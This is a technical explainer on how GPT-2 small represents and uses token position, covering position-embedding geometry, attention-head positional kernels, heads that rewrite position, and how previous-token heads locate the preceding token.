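The cosine of 0.05 is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes it in one place as an average over pairs and in another as a maximum, with a random baseline of about 0.1. A maximum of 0.05 would be impressively small, but an average of 0.05 would not, since the average absolute cosine between random directions in 768 dimensions is about 0.03. The context vectors ctx_c also mostly reflect topic, since their average cosine is 0.44 within a document and 0.10 between documents. Averaging over 512 positions removes nearly everything about the individual tokens. The result therefore separates position from topic, which is a weaker claim than separating position from the token at that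 position.

The position signal persists through the layers, and some of them must add to what the original embeddings supply. With random tokens as input, Song and Zhong found that the average vector was 10.9 times longer after one layer than at the input, and 110 times longer at the end. Its cosine with the input vector was close to zero after every layer. These figures describe whole vectors, but the principal components of the positional basis also grew dramatically. Ning and colleagues, who describe their model as larger, also saw the wavy curve in every layer after averaging over texts.

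Averaging over texts does not show where that information came from. BLOOM, a language model that uses ALiBi, adds no position vectors to its stream, yet the relative norm of its positional basis rises from 0.012 at the input to 0.138 after one layer and 0.342 after five. Attention alone can evidently create a positional basis, so part of GPT-2's may come from the causal mask or from ALiBi-like biases toward nearby tokens in its heads. Anything else that varies with position would also end up in pos_t, such as the typical wording of an article's opening if many of the sampled texts began at the start of an article.

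### Three dimensions or eleven?

The estimated rank of the positional basis falls from 15 at the input, where the basis is nearly W_pos with its mean removed, to 9 by the end of layer 10. The difference between Yedidia's three components and Song and Zhong's rank of about eleven is therefore not due to the position signal spreading into more dimensions as it passes through the model.

The numbers differ because three is the number of directions needed to hold about 90 per cent of the variance of W_pos, while the estimated rank counts every direction that stands out from noise, however little variance it holds. A direction with half a per cent of the variance can be left out of the first count without much loss. Averaging over thousands of texts leaves little noise, so the estimated rank includes weak directions too.

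The stable rank, another measure of dimensionality, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them, so strong directions dominate it. A value of 2.05 at the input means that the strongest direction accounts for 1/2.05, or 49 per cent, of the total. For the random walk discussed with the helix, the first component held 61 per cent, which would make the stable rank about 1.6. Three dimensions are enough to describe the curve's overall shape, and about 30 are enough for a close copy of W_pos, as the singular values showed. An experiment that deletes position information from the stream also has to remove the weak directions, because a head can multiply a small difference by large weights.

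### A positional part inside the query-key matrix

Song and Zhong also look for the separation in the heads' weights. For most heads, they claim, the matrix that compares queries with keys has the form

W = V L Vᵀ + D + noise

The columns of V are the leading directions of the positional basis, L is a small matrix, and D is diagonal. To check this decomposition of W, they removed W's diagonal, rotated the rest into the positional basis and set small entries to zero. In many heads, the remaining large entries lay in the corner corresponding to the first 20 or so position directions.

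Now suppose each vector is a position part a plus a content part c at right angles to it, and that D multiplies every direction by the same number d. The score for two vectors becomes

aᵀ(V L Vᵀ + D)a′ + d (c · c′)

and the mixed terms disappear. The first part compares positions, while the second favours keys whose content resembles the query's.

This sum is a useful summary of where W's large entries are, but its noise term cannot be negligible. A GPT-2 head's queries and keys have 64 numbers each, so W has rank 64 at most, while a D that multiplies all 768 directions by the same number has rank 768. The noise must therefore cancel D along at least 684 directions, which makes its overall size at least 94 per cent of D's. Its individual entries can still be small because there are nearly 590,000 of them.

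The diagonal part also describes only one way of matching tokens. Kamoda and colleagues found that L0H1 gives its highest token–token scores to identical tokens, which fits the formula. L0H7 gives high scores to different tokens that belong together, such as "sap" when the current token is "iens" (as in "sapiens"), which requires token weights off the diagonal.

Song and Zhong found that in more than 43 per cent of GPT-2 small's heads (at least 62 of 144), the positional part of the score is highest at the current position for over 80 per cent of positions. Most of these heads are in the early layers. They argue that this produces local attention, since in a smooth table the neighbours of a peak also have high values. For this test they added the global mean μ to every positional vector because it made the peak more common. The extra terms include μᵀWpos_j, which depends only on the key's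 position and can favour later keys. Smoothness doesn't make a peak sharp, as the dot products on the helix showed, so this finding explains a broad preference for recent tokens better than it explains a head that attends to only one.

The paper's second theorem shows that if position and content directions are nearly orthogonal, a single matrix can hold four nearly independent sets of weights, one for each pairing of position and content on the query and key sides. The exponential of the score then factors into four terms, with a relative error proportional to the overlap between the directions. Two of these terms are mixed, pairing position with content. Near-orthogonality lets a head control the mixed terms separately, but training determines whether they are zero.

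In later layers, "content" can itself depend on position. In the induction heads that Song and Zhong examined, the content–content part of the score drives attention to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This works only if an earlier head has copied each token's identity into the vector at the next position. The copying uses position, but the decomposition counts its result as content.

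### What the averages hide

Suppose one of the 768 numbers in the stream has the values 1 and 3 at two successive positions in text A, and 5 and 11 at the same positions in text B. The global mean is 5, the two position effects are −2 and +2, and the two text effects are −3 and +3. The number rises by 2 in text A and by 6 in text B, but the position effects give a rise of 4 for both. The residuals, which are +1 and −1 in A and −1 and +1 in B, make up the difference. A plot of the position effects leaves out the residuals, so it would look just as clean however large they were.

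In GPT-2 small, the resid term holds ordinary information about individual tokens and any interaction between token and position. Song and Zhong say it is not negligible and leave its higher-order effects to future work. No published study appears to have measured this interaction in GPT-2 small's later layers, although recent work has measured similar interactions elsewhere.

*Everyone Was Right* (2026) examines how language models combine a word with its class. Its interaction measure is near zero at layer 0 (0.0009 to 0.0088) but reaches 0.0455 to 0.2449 in deeper layers. Position and token information could follow the same pattern in GPT-2 small, because the model only adds them together at the input and every later MLP can combine them, but the experiment does not show that they do.

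A large residual would not settle the matter either. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), the current token and the task a model was performing seemed to interact strongly in its late layers. But when the model's output scores were added to the regression, they accounted for essentially all of that interaction, so the extra signal was part of the model's prediction of the next token. In GPT-2 small, a late-layer residual that varies with token and position could have the same source, because the likely next word differs between the start and the middle of an article.

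*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) studies how position and content interact in attention. It splits the vectors of image models into a mean, a position part and a content part, then finds the pairs of directions through which these parts affect attention scores. The method doesn't seem to depend on images, so it could be tried on GPT-2 small.

A permutation test would need more adaptation. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) calls a head positional on an input if its attention scores stay at the same positions when the key vectors are swapped, and symbolic if each score depends only on the key vector, regardless of its position. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) turns these definitions into two metrics, which can also capture behaviour between the extremes. In GPT-2, though, the position information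 is inside the key vector and moves with it, so every head would count as symbolic. To avoid this, one would have to swap the tokens before adding the position embeddings. That works well in layer 0, but in later layers the swap also changes what earlier heads have written at many other positions.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) averages by token instead of by position. It replaces each head's attention with its average for each pair of vocabulary items, wherever they appear in the text. Starting from the input embeddings, these averages and the model's own MLPs reproduce how each token's mean vector changes from layer to layer, in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. The heads that depart most from their averages include positional heads. A token's mean vector can therefore be predicted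 without tracking position, but the vectors of its individual occurrences can still differ by position.

Measuring the interaction directly would require a separate average for each combination of token and position, and ordinary text has too few examples for that. Song and Zhong's sample contains about 3.3 million tokens. A token that makes up 4 per cent of the text would appear about 256 times at each position, which is enough for a reasonable average. A token that occurs once in 100,000 would appear only 33 times across all 512 positions. Artificial prompts avoid this shortage. Yedidia's extended positional embeddings were measured on prompts that repeat one token, so they already hold the token fixed. If position and token were purely additive, the curves for different repeated tokens would differ only by a constant shift.

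## How early attention heads weight tokens by distance and rewrite position

In GPT-2 small's first layer, an attention score is roughly the sum of a token part and a position part. Softmax turns that sum into a product, so each head has a profile of how much attention it would give each position if all the tokens were the same. Gibson calls this profile the positional kernel. A few heads in the next two layers write position back into the residual stream, in directions that the original embeddings hardly use.

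### Splitting attention into position and content

Write a head's key at position i as the sum of a vector P[i], which depends only on the position, and a vector E[i], which depends on the text:

key_i = P[i] + E[i]

For a query q_n at position n, the exponential of the attention score then splits into two factors:

exp(q_n · key_i / 8) = exp(q_n · P[i] / 8) × exp(q_n · E[i] / 8)

Call the right-hand factor content_n(i). The positional kernel is the softmax of the positional scores alone:

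pos_n(i) = exp(q_n · P[i] / 8) / Σ_j exp(q_n · P[j] / 8)

where j runs from 0 to n. The head's actual attention weight is

weight_n(i) = pos_n(i) content_n(i) / Σ_j pos_n(j) content_n(j)

The split between P[i] and E[i] is ambiguous, because adding the same vector to every P[i] and subtracting it from every E[i] leaves every key unchanged. This shift multiplies all the positional factors by the same number, which the division in the kernel cancels.

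If the kernel is flat, the content factors alone determine the weights. If it is steep, a distant token needs a much larger content factor than a near one to get a similar weight.

The query q_n depends on both the current token and its position, so a head could have a different kernel for every token. Gibson found that the kernel's spread depends only weakly on the current token. Kamoda and colleagues likewise found that the mixed position–token terms mattered least when they removed one term of the score at a time. The current token still affects the kernel slightly through LayerNorm.

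An unrefereed forum post, *Positional kernels of attention heads*, plots the kernels of the first-layer heads, with queries taken from a chapter of the Bible. L0H3, L0H4 and L0H7 have local kernels, which drop off sharply within a few tokens. L0H5 and L0H11 spread their weight almost evenly over the whole text. The kernels of the other seven heads, including L0H9, decay slowly.

The local kernels keep their shape as the query moves. A head's kernel at position 100 is nearly a copy of its kernel at position 50, shifted by 50 places. GPT-2 small has no built-in measure of distance, so the head's weights must produce this regularity from the position embeddings.

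### Why nearby tokens score higher

The six-term decomposition by Kamoda and colleagues, which appeared in the peer-reviewed Findings of NAACL 2025, shows how the first-layer weights do this. Apart from LayerNorm's divisors, two of the terms depend only on position:

b · p_j / σ_j and p_iᵀ M p_j / (σ_i σ_j)

The vector b comes from the head's query bias, which the head adds to every query, so the term on the left depends only on the key's position, j. In L0H1 and L0H7, the heads that Kamoda and colleagues examine most closely, this term rises steadily with j. The causal mask hides all later tokens, so the term is always highest at the current token. The algebra of the helix allowed for such a term, as a constant part of the query that favours keys further along the axis. Kamoda and colleagues compare the term to ALiBi's distance penalty, except that GPT-2 small learned it in training.

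If the term rises linearly by s per position, a key k places back gets e^(−sk/8) times the weight of the current one. The weight therefore decays exponentially with distance, at the same rate for every query position. Another unrefereed post, *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, reports this kind of decay over about 50 tokens in six first-layer heads. If "about 50 tokens" means that the weight falls by a factor of e every 50 places, then s is 8/50, or 0.16.

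The term on the right compares the two positions. For a query at position 500, it rises and falls in waves as j varies, but it too is high near the current token. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and applied softmax, the weight was concentrated on nearby tokens, with almost no trace of the waves. Softmax suppresses them because a distant peak 40 lower than the nearest one gets about 1/150 as much weight.

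Kamoda and colleagues then compared the prediction from position alone with measured attention on OpenWebText. The two were similar for L0H7 but differed for L0H1, which they attribute to the token–token term. In L0H1, that term ranges from about −47 to 127 and is highest for identical tokens, while the position comparison ranges only from about −40 to 0. An identical token that scores 100 more than an unrelated one has its relative attention weight multiplied by e^12.5, or about 270,000, which outweighs any distance penalty in the position comparison.

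The positional terms can also vary with token content, because σ_j depends on the token at j. Kamoda and colleagues therefore plotted the comparison term with the smallest, average and largest σ_j across all tokens. Another term in the score depends only on the key's token and tends to be larger for rare tokens. Its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68 in L0H7 and −0.31 in L0H1, so a rare token can receive more attention than its distance alone would give it.

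Combining the kernels with the token–token scores helps narrow down what a head does. For each head, Kamoda and colleagues measured how well its token–token term picks out the tokens that most often come immediately before a given token in OpenWebText. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Kernel | First-layer heads, with their scores for common token pairs |
|---|---|
| Local | L0H7 0.88, L0H4 0.69, L0H3 0.63 |
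| Slowly decaying | L0H6 0.79, L0H0 0.73, L0H10 0.62, L0H2 0.55, L0H8 0.44, L0H1 0.40, L0H9 0.40 |
| Near-uniform | L0H11 0.81, L0H5 0.29 |

L0H7 has the highest score and a local kernel, as expected of a head that joins the pieces of a split word. L0H11 scores nearly as high, but its kernel is almost flat. When the current token is "Jackson", the head could give as much attention to a "Michael" 200 tokens back as to one directly before it. L0H11 may therefore be attending to related words anywhere in the text, although its token preferences alone would suggest a word-joining head.

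The account is incomplete even for L0H7. A head that joins word pieces should attend to the previous token when the current one continues a word and ignore it when the current one is a complete word. Kamoda and colleagues say they have not explained how the model switches this attention off for complete words.

### Duplicate-token heads

A duplicate-token head attends to earlier copies of the current token. L0H1, L0H10 and L0H5 all match the same content in this way but differ in their positional kernels. According to *Positional kernels of attention heads*, L0H1 and L0H10 favour nearby copies, while L0H5 attends to copies almost equally at any distance.

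The current token counts as a match for itself, so it competes with the earlier copy for attention. If a head's kernel falls by a factor of e every 50 tokens and the two matching tokens receive all its attention, a copy 10 tokens back would get 45 per cent and one 100 tokens back would get 12 per cent. With a flat kernel, the copy would get 50 per cent at either distance.

The post notes that L0H1 and L0H10 are more active than L0H5 in a known circuit for indirect objects, and suggests that they serve grammatical tasks, which require local attention. L0H5 might instead detect repetitions far back in the text for later heads to use. Nobody seems to have tested whether the heads differ in this way by removing each one and varying the distance between the copies.

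Adler and colleagues found that L0H5 was the strongest of these heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, with 72 per cent of its attention on the earlier occurrence. This supports the view that distance has little effect on its attention, but if there was only one earlier copy, a flat kernel would put less attention there. In that case, either L0H5's kernel dips at the current position or something else in its score raises the earlier copy relative to the current token.

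### Effective token count

To compare kernels across all 144 heads, it helps to reduce each one to a single number. The effective token count is

ETC = 1 / Σ_i pos_n(i)²

If a kernel spreads its weight evenly over m tokens, the squared weights add up to m × (1/m)² = 1/m, so the ETC is m. For the weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the squares add up to 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.015625 + 0.015625 = 0.34375, so the ETC is about 2.9. This head attends to four tokens, but about as broadly as a head that weights three tokens equally. An exponential kernel that falls by a factor of e every 50 tokens has an ETC of about 100.

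The ETC also indicates how much one token's content affects the attention paid to the others. The denominator of the attention weight, Σ_j pos_n(j) content_n(j), is a weighted average of content factors. If the tokens were independent draws from the same source, its variance would be the variance of a single content factor divided by the ETC. With an ETC of 100, its standard deviation would be a tenth of a single factor's, so the denominator can be treated as nearly constant within a given kind of text. The head's output is then close to a sum over recent tokens, each weighted by its distance and its own content factor.

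*Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* combines the six heads that share a decay rate into a single "contextual circuit", which acts approximately as a bag of the previous 50 tokens. The circuit's output records which tokens occurred recently but little about their order. It is still useful to the MLP that follows. For example, neuron 704 in that layer responds to British rather than American text. Tokens such as "favour" and "centre" raise its activation, while "favor" and "center" lower it. The approximation assumes that tokens are independent, which is not true of real text, and it is worst for L0H6 and L0H8, which give extra weight to keywords.

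### Kernels in later layers

After layer 0, one can no longer read P[i] from the weights, because the keys also contain what earlier layers have written. *Positional kernels of attention heads* estimates P[i] by averaging a head's keys at each position over text from OpenWebText. About 500 samples are enough for a stable result. The method assumes that the average of E[i] is the same at every position, so the average key is P[i] plus a constant vector, which cancels in the softmax.

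This assumption gets weaker with depth. Later layers may represent position in ways that depend on the text, such as the number of the current sentence. That information is part of E[i], but its average rises through the text, so the method counts part of it as P[i]. The first few positions cause a more obvious problem, since later heads often attend to the end-of-text marker when little else in the text is relevant to them. The post therefore leaves out roughly the first five positions when calculating later kernels and their ETCs, and presents the results as a rough guide.

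Even where the assumption holds, a kernel differs from a head's average attention pattern. Softmax exponentiates the content scores, so a position where they vary more receives more attention on average, even if their mean is the same. For normally distributed scores, the average content factor is e^(mean + variance/2). Raising the variance from 1 to 2 with the mean fixed increases this factor by 65 per cent without changing the kernel.

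With those reservations, the post's map of ETCs for 512-token inputs shows clear differences between layers. Layer 1 has more broad kernels than layers 2 and 3, and many of its heads behave almost like fixed kernels, with little dependence on content. Local kernels are common in layers 2 to 4. In layer 5, the known induction heads L5H0, L5H1 and L5H5 stand out because their kernels are nearly uniform, as expected of heads that must find a match wherever it occurs. GPT-2 medium has a similar arrangement, as does GPT-2 XL to some extent. The post suggests that the model first builds a rough summary of the surrounding text and then works out local grammar, but the kernels show only where the heads can easily attend.

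Leaving out the first positions can also hide what a head mainly does. L1H3 and L1H8 put most of their attention on the first position for nearly every query, so a kernel calculated without that position describes only how they distribute the rest. The amount of attention they put on the first position itself carries information.

### Five heads that write position again

Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's 144 heads by how far each one's output departs from a prediction based only on the types of token in the text. Duplicate-token heads ranked near the bottom because "attend to the same token" is a rule about token types. L1H8, L1H2 and L1H3 were the top three, L2H7 was fifth and L1H10 was seventh. The output of all five depends mainly on position.

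To measure this, Adler and colleagues took each head's output and subtracted its average output for the same query token. The word "the" would otherwise produce different outputs from "cat" for reasons unrelated to position. They then fitted each coordinate of the remainder, Δ, with a smooth function of the query's position p:

Δ(p) ≈ c₀ + c₁p̃ + c₂p̃² + Σ_k [a_k sin(2πkp̃) + b_k cos(2πkp̃)]

where p̃ is p divided by the length of the text and k runs from 1 to 4. These 11 coefficients per coordinate accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of the variance in the five heads' outputs. This is a demanding test. A probe can often recover position from a head's output even when position makes up very little of it.

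Regressing Δ on the rows of W_pos instead explained 61 to 67 per cent of its variance, compared with at most 13 per cent for the layer-1 heads outside the group. A probe could partly recover position from L2H1's output (R² = 0.56), even though a linear function of W_pos explained no more than 4 per cent of the variance. The gap between 61–67 and 90–99 per cent is puzzling, because a regression on 768 numbers per position should be at least as flexible as one on 11. Different samples or a penalty on large coefficients could account for the gap, but Adler and colleagues do not explain it.

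The paper says in its main text that these heads move the position of the token they attend to, but argues in its appendix that they re-encode the query's position. The evidence for re-encoding varies from head to head.

- L1H2 usually attends to the token just before the query, so the query's position and the key's are almost the same and the data can hardly tell them apart. They do rule out a record of the distance between the two, which would be nearly constant.
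- L1H10 attends to tokens at widely varying distances. Distance explains 26 per cent of the variance in its output, against 66 per cent for the query's position, and adds nothing once the regression includes that position. But a head that averages over many earlier tokens also averages their positions, and that average rises with the query's own. L1H10 could therefore be copying key positions after all.
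- L1H3, L1H8 and L2H7 attend mostly to the first position, whose value vector is the same for every query. They cannot be copying a changing position from there.

These last heads can still signal position by varying how much attention they give to the first token. Let a(p) be that amount, v₀ the first token's value after the head's output matrix, and v̄ the average value of the other tokens the head attends to. The head's output is

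a(p)v₀ + (1 − a(p))v̄ = v̄ + a(p)(v₀ − v̄)

so it moves along the line from v̄ to v₀ as a(p) changes. Adler and colleagues found that a regression on W_pos explained 99.6 per cent of the variance in a(p) for L1H3, 93.5 per cent for L1H8 and 91.1 per cent for L2H7. As the query moves through the text, the amount tends to fall in L1H3 and L1H8 and to rise in L2H7. By itself it accounts for only 23 to 41 per cent of the variance in Δ. The rest of the positional signal comes from changes in how the heads divide their attention among nearby tokens.

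A regression on W_pos does not prove that W_pos is the source. The number of tokens visible under the causal mask is also a fixed function of position, so it would fit equally well. Shifting the position embeddings without changing the mask would distinguish between these explanations, but Adler and colleagues do not report this test.

### A second copy of the position signal

The directions of these heads' outputs suggest that they write new position signals rather than simply strengthening the position embedding already in the residual stream. Ten principal components capture 99.8 per cent of the variance of W_pos over positions 8 to 191. Only 0.2 per cent of L1H8's positional output lies within those ten directions, and the share is 18.8 per cent for L2H7, the highest of the five. The new signals are 0.97 to 1.90 times as long as the original. Song and Zhong's averages showed that a position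 signal persists through the layers but could not show how much of it was new, and these results answer part of that question.

Each head writes a smooth curve that lies almost entirely in two dimensions. L1H2 and L1H10 use largely the same directions, with an overlap of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, while L1H8 and L2H7 have an overlap of only 0.02. Two random planes in 768 dimensions would overlap by about 0.004.

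To test whether the model uses the new signal, Adler and colleagues found 20 directions that held 88 per cent of the five heads' combined positional output and deleted those directions from the heads' outputs. They left the original position embedding in the residual stream.

| Deletion | Increase in next-token loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| The 20 directions, from the five heads | 0.0117 |
| The same directions, from other layer-1 heads | 0.0003 |
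| 20 random directions | 0.0011 |

Adler and colleagues emphasise that the effect is 38 times the control, but that ratio applies only when the control is the deletion from other heads. Compared with deleting random directions, the ratio is about 11. An increase of 0.0117 nats raises perplexity by about 1.2 per cent, so the signal matters, but the model still performs fairly well without it. Some of the increase may be unrelated to position, because deleting a direction removes the heads' constant output along it as well as the part that varies.

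The loss increased most for tokens inside numbers (0.028) and for tokens that begin a word (0.016). It barely changed for punctuation and fell slightly for tokens that continue a word. Among later heads, those in layer 2 changed their attention the most. Adler and colleagues conclude that the rewritten signal helps the model progress through a sequence, such as to the next number in a count, more than it helps the model join word pieces.

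They suggest, explicitly as interpretation, three possible advantages of a second copy: it is free of token content, later heads can receive it at a strength independent of the original's, and it can stretch or compress parts of the position scale. The argument about token content is the weakest for GPT-2 small, since W_pos already lies mostly outside the strong token directions. Reshaping the scale is more plausible, because softmax makes a(p) a nonlinear function of position.

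In Gemma-2-2B, a newer model with rotary embeddings, the same survey found no group of positional heads in the early layers. Adler and colleagues attribute this to the rotary method, which affects queries and keys but puts no absolute position into the values. That explains why Gemma-2 has no position embedding for a head to copy, but not why it lacks heads like L1H3, which need only vary their attention to the first token. Under the rotary method, a query's distance from the first token is its position, so Gemma-2 could have learned to do the same. The two models also differ in size, training data and much else, so comparing them cannot show which difference is responsible.

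## How heads find the previous token

Previous-token heads attend mainly to the token just before the current one. A model needs their output to process words in order, join the pieces of a split word and continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. Given the helix, such a head could simply rotate the current position's vector back by one place and look for the key that matches. In an unrefereed forum post from August 2023, a sequel to the one about the helix, Yedidia found signs that GPT-2 small instead uses a method that does not depend on the exact values in W_pos.

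### Averaging neighbouring position embeddings

Yedidia split the rows of W_pos into groups of five consecutive positions and replaced each row with its group's average, so all five positions had the same embedding. The model's output hardly changed. Groups of 10 and 20 also did little harm, and performance only started to break down with groups of around 50 to 100.

One test prompt contained about a dozen requests to repeat a string exactly, each followed by the correct reply except the last. The last string was "apple orange", and the model gave "apple" or a variant of it a probability of more than 99 per cent as the next token. When Yedidia swapped the two words, "orange" got more than 99 per cent. Both results held after the averaging. If the position embeddings were the model's only source of order, two neighbouring words in the same group would have been interchangeable, and the model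 should have split the probability between them.

The attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11, the main previous-token heads, also looked nearly the same as before. In plots of all 144 heads, Yedidia at first glance saw little change in most of them. The exceptions were L0H4 and L0H7, which have local kernels and sit in the first layer, so they have to work from W_pos directly. Heads in later layers can use the first layer's output.

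Yedidia's explanation is that the causal mask lets the output of a head with broad attention change at every position, even where the position embeddings do not.

The slowly decaying heads in the first layer seem well suited to this. Suppose a head's weights fall by a factor of e every 50 tokens, and treat a short stretch of the helix as a straight line with one unit between neighbouring positions. Part of the head's output is then a weighted average, m, of the position embeddings it attends to. At each new position n, this average moves about 2 per cent of the way towards the newest embedding:

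m_n = m_{n−1} + 0.02 (p_n − m_{n−1})

With the original W_pos, the average m_n trails about 50 units behind p_n, so it moves by one unit per position. Grouping the rows makes p_n constant within each group, with a jump between groups, but m_n still moves at every position because it trails p_n by much more than the size of one jump.

| Group size | Movement at the first position of a group | Movement at the last position of a group |
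|---|---|---|
| 1 (original W_pos) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1.20 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 1.57 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 2.29 | 0.32 |

These figures come from a simplified calculation, and nobody has measured the equivalent in GPT-2 small. Grouping the rows would also change the head's weights, which depend on W_pos. But the calculation shows how the model could tolerate groups of 10 so well, and the steps become very uneven at about the group sizes where Yedidia saw performance break down. On this account, the model gets the approximate position from W_pos and the steps in between from the mask.

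### Blocking attention to the previous position

Yedidia then kept W_pos unchanged and, at every fifth position, set the attention weight on the previous position to zero in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted the attention pattern of L4H11, in the next layer.

L4H11 therefore depends on earlier heads attending to the previous token. The experiment is weaker evidence that the signal originates in the mask, because the same intervention also removes anything that earlier previous-token heads copy forward. A head with two-thirds of its attention on the previous token would lose most of its output. Blocking only the heads with broad kernels, and then only the previous-token heads, would separate these two effects, but Yedidia reports neither experiment.

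### How many previous-token heads there are

Under a loose definition, nearly half of GPT-2 small's heads are previous-token heads. Yedidia averaged each head's attention at each fixed distance from the current token. In 69 of the 144 heads, the average was highest at a distance of one.

He ranked these heads by dividing the second-highest average by the highest, so a lower ratio means a cleaner head. L4H11 came first with 0.01, followed by L5H6 with 0.18, then L2H2 and L3H3 with 0.33 each. The next seven heads (L6H8, L7H0, L2H4, L1H0, L3H7, L8H7 and L3H2) had ratios between 0.43 and 0.52.

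Yedidia takes the ratio of 0.33 to mean that the previous token gets about twice as much attention as all the others combined. This is right if attention falls by the same factor with each further step back, since the shares are then 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on. But the ratio would also be 0.33 if a head put 0.3 of its attention on the previous token and 0.1 on the one before that, and spread the remaining 0.6 over hundreds of others.

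### The position signal in later layers

L2H2 reads the residual stream after two layers have added to it, so Yedidia needed to know what the position signal looks like at that point. He gave the model a prompt of one token repeated 1,024 times, took the residual stream at a given layer and subtracted its mean over all positions. He calls the remainder at each position the extended positional embedding for that layer. At the input, this is the position embedding minus the mean position embedding, because the token embedding is the same at every position and cancels out.

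The result was almost the same whichever token was repeated, and averaging over 100 such prompts changed it little. This suggests that position and token combine almost additively in these prompts, though each prompt repeats a single token and so is very different from ordinary text.

The extended positional embeddings at layer 2 also form a helix. Their three leading directions span nearly the same space as those of W_pos, at angles of 8, 9 and 10 degrees, but the curve inside that space is different, so using the rows of W_pos to read positions from layer 2 would give wrong answers. The layer 2 embeddings also have only about a third as many entries far from zero as W_pos, which Yedidia could not explain.

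The small angles are hard to reconcile with the finding by Adler and colleagues that several layer-1 heads write strong position signals almost entirely outside the main directions of W_pos. The two measurements used different prompts, and Adler and colleagues looked at positions 8 to 191 while Yedidia looked at all 1,024. It is unclear whether these differences explain the discrepancy.

Prompts that repeat one token also miss part of the mask's effect. Without W_pos, every vector in such a prompt would be identical, and so would any average of them, so the mask could not create a position signal. It can only modify differences that W_pos has introduced. In ordinary text, the mask can also act on differences between tokens, and the extended positional embeddings leave out that contribution.

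### Rising scores and a suppressed current token

Before masking, L2H2's attention scores increase from earlier to later tokens near the current position, and they keep increasing into the tokens that the mask hides. The current token is an exception, with an unusually low score. Once the mask removes the later tokens, the previous token has the highest remaining score.

Yedidia explains the rise by the direction of the query. As the dot products on the helix showed, a query that points straight at its target barely separates it from its neighbours. With an illustrative turn of 500 positions, the scores differ by only 1 − cos(2π/500), or about 0.00008. Suppose instead that the query points along the tangent to the circle at position m. If the circle turns through the angle ω per position, key j gets the score sin(ω(j − m)), which is steepest at m. Neighbouring positions then differ by

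sin(2π/500) ≈ 0.0126

This is about 160 times as much. The head has to multiply the sine by only about 80 to give one position e times the weight of the next.

The larger margin matters because the position directions also pick up token information and other content, which Yedidia describes as substantial leakage. If leakage moved each key's score up or down by 0.005, it could reverse the order of two keys whose scores differ by 0.00008, but keys whose scores differ by 0.0126 would stay in the right order.

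A fixed query-key matrix can produce the tangent because turning a vector by 90 degrees is the same operation at every position. On a circle, the tangent points in the same direction as the vector for the position a quarter turn ahead, which is 125 places ahead in this example. The mask hides that position, so the most recent tokens score highest among the visible tokens nearby.

With a circle alone, the sine would rise again further back, and a token 375 places behind would get the maximum score of 1. The helix's climb can prevent this by lowering the scores of distant tokens. If the query points exactly along the helix's tangent, the helix has to climb by about three times its radius each turn. A smaller climb would be enough if the head's weights amplified the direction of the axis.

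The low score at the current token comes from its content. Yedidia found that L2H2 attends less to tokens whose embeddings match the current token's, the opposite of what a duplicate-token head does. The current token always matches itself, so the head always attends less to it. The same dip appears in all six early heads that Yedidia plotted: L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7.

An invented example shows how the two parts work together and why repeated tokens break the mechanism. Suppose position gives each token a third of the weight of the token after it, and matching the current token divides a token's weight by 50.

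| Token attended to | Share when no earlier token matches | Share when the previous token is identical |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 4% | 10% |
| Previous | 64% | 3% |
| Two back | 21% | 57% |
| All earlier ones | 11% | 29% |

If the text contains "had had", the head at the second "had" suppresses attention to both copies and attends mostly to the word before them. Yedidia saw this kind of flaw in L4H11's attention pattern where two consecutive tokens were identical. A head that used position alone should still find the previous token when tokens repeat, so the flaw is good evidence that the head also uses token content.

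In a long run of identical tokens, the suppression applies to every token equally and cancels out, and the current token gets the most attention. The prompts used to measure extended positional embeddings consist entirely of such a run. The early previous-token heads therefore can't work normally on these prompts, and from layer 2 onwards the measured signal may not include what these heads contribute in ordinary text.

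### L4H11 as a combiner

L4H11's scores peak sharply at the previous token instead of dipping at the current one. Comparing contents can raise or lower the scores of tokens that match the current one, but it cannot by itself identify the previous token. Yedidia concludes that L4H11 reads information earlier heads wrote to the residual stream and combines the noisier signals of the six early heads into a clean one.

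He tested this by averaging the extended positional embeddings in groups of 10 just before each head. This severely damaged L2H2's attention pattern but had little effect on L4H11's. In the earlier test, averaging W_pos had not hurt L2H2, presumably because layers 0 and 1 came between the change and the head. Extended positional embeddings may omit what the early previous-token heads write in ordinary text, so averaging them would leave that information intact for L4H11, as Yedidia's account requires.

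How L4H11 combines the signals is still conjecture. The early heads may copy information about the token at position i − 1 to position i, so that L4H11's query at i contains that information and matches the key at i − 1. But if they copied only the token's identity, the query would also match every earlier occurrence of the same token. When the previous token was "the", for example, L4H11 would often attend to an earlier "the" instead, and its attention pattern would be less clean than it is. The early heads probably also copy some position information, which their value vectors could supply.

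Combining several heads should average out their individual errors but not an error they share. All six heads suppress tokens that match the current one, which would explain why L4H11 also performs worse on repeated tokens.

To find out what L4H11 does for the rest of the model, Yedidia used another prompt that asks for exact repetition, this time of "ninja turtle pirate". After the reply began with "ninja", the model gave "turtle" a probability of 99 per cent. An induction head can make this prediction if a previous-token head has recorded at "turtle" that the token before it was "ninja".

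Yedidia edited L4H11's attention so that this record would appear at "pirate" instead, and doubled the head's output. The model then gave "pirate" 65 per cent and "turtle" 26 per cent. The odds moved from at least 99 to 1 for "turtle" to 2.5 to 1 for "pirate".

Without the doubling, the edit made little difference. Yedidia speculates that later heads also read the output of the early previous-token heads directly, so L4H11 has to write more strongly than usual to outweigh them. The intervention shows that L4H11's output can redirect copying, but only at an artificial strength, so it doesn't establish that ordinary copying depends on L4H11.

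The weights support the link to induction heads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures how closely one component's output directions line up with another's input directions:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

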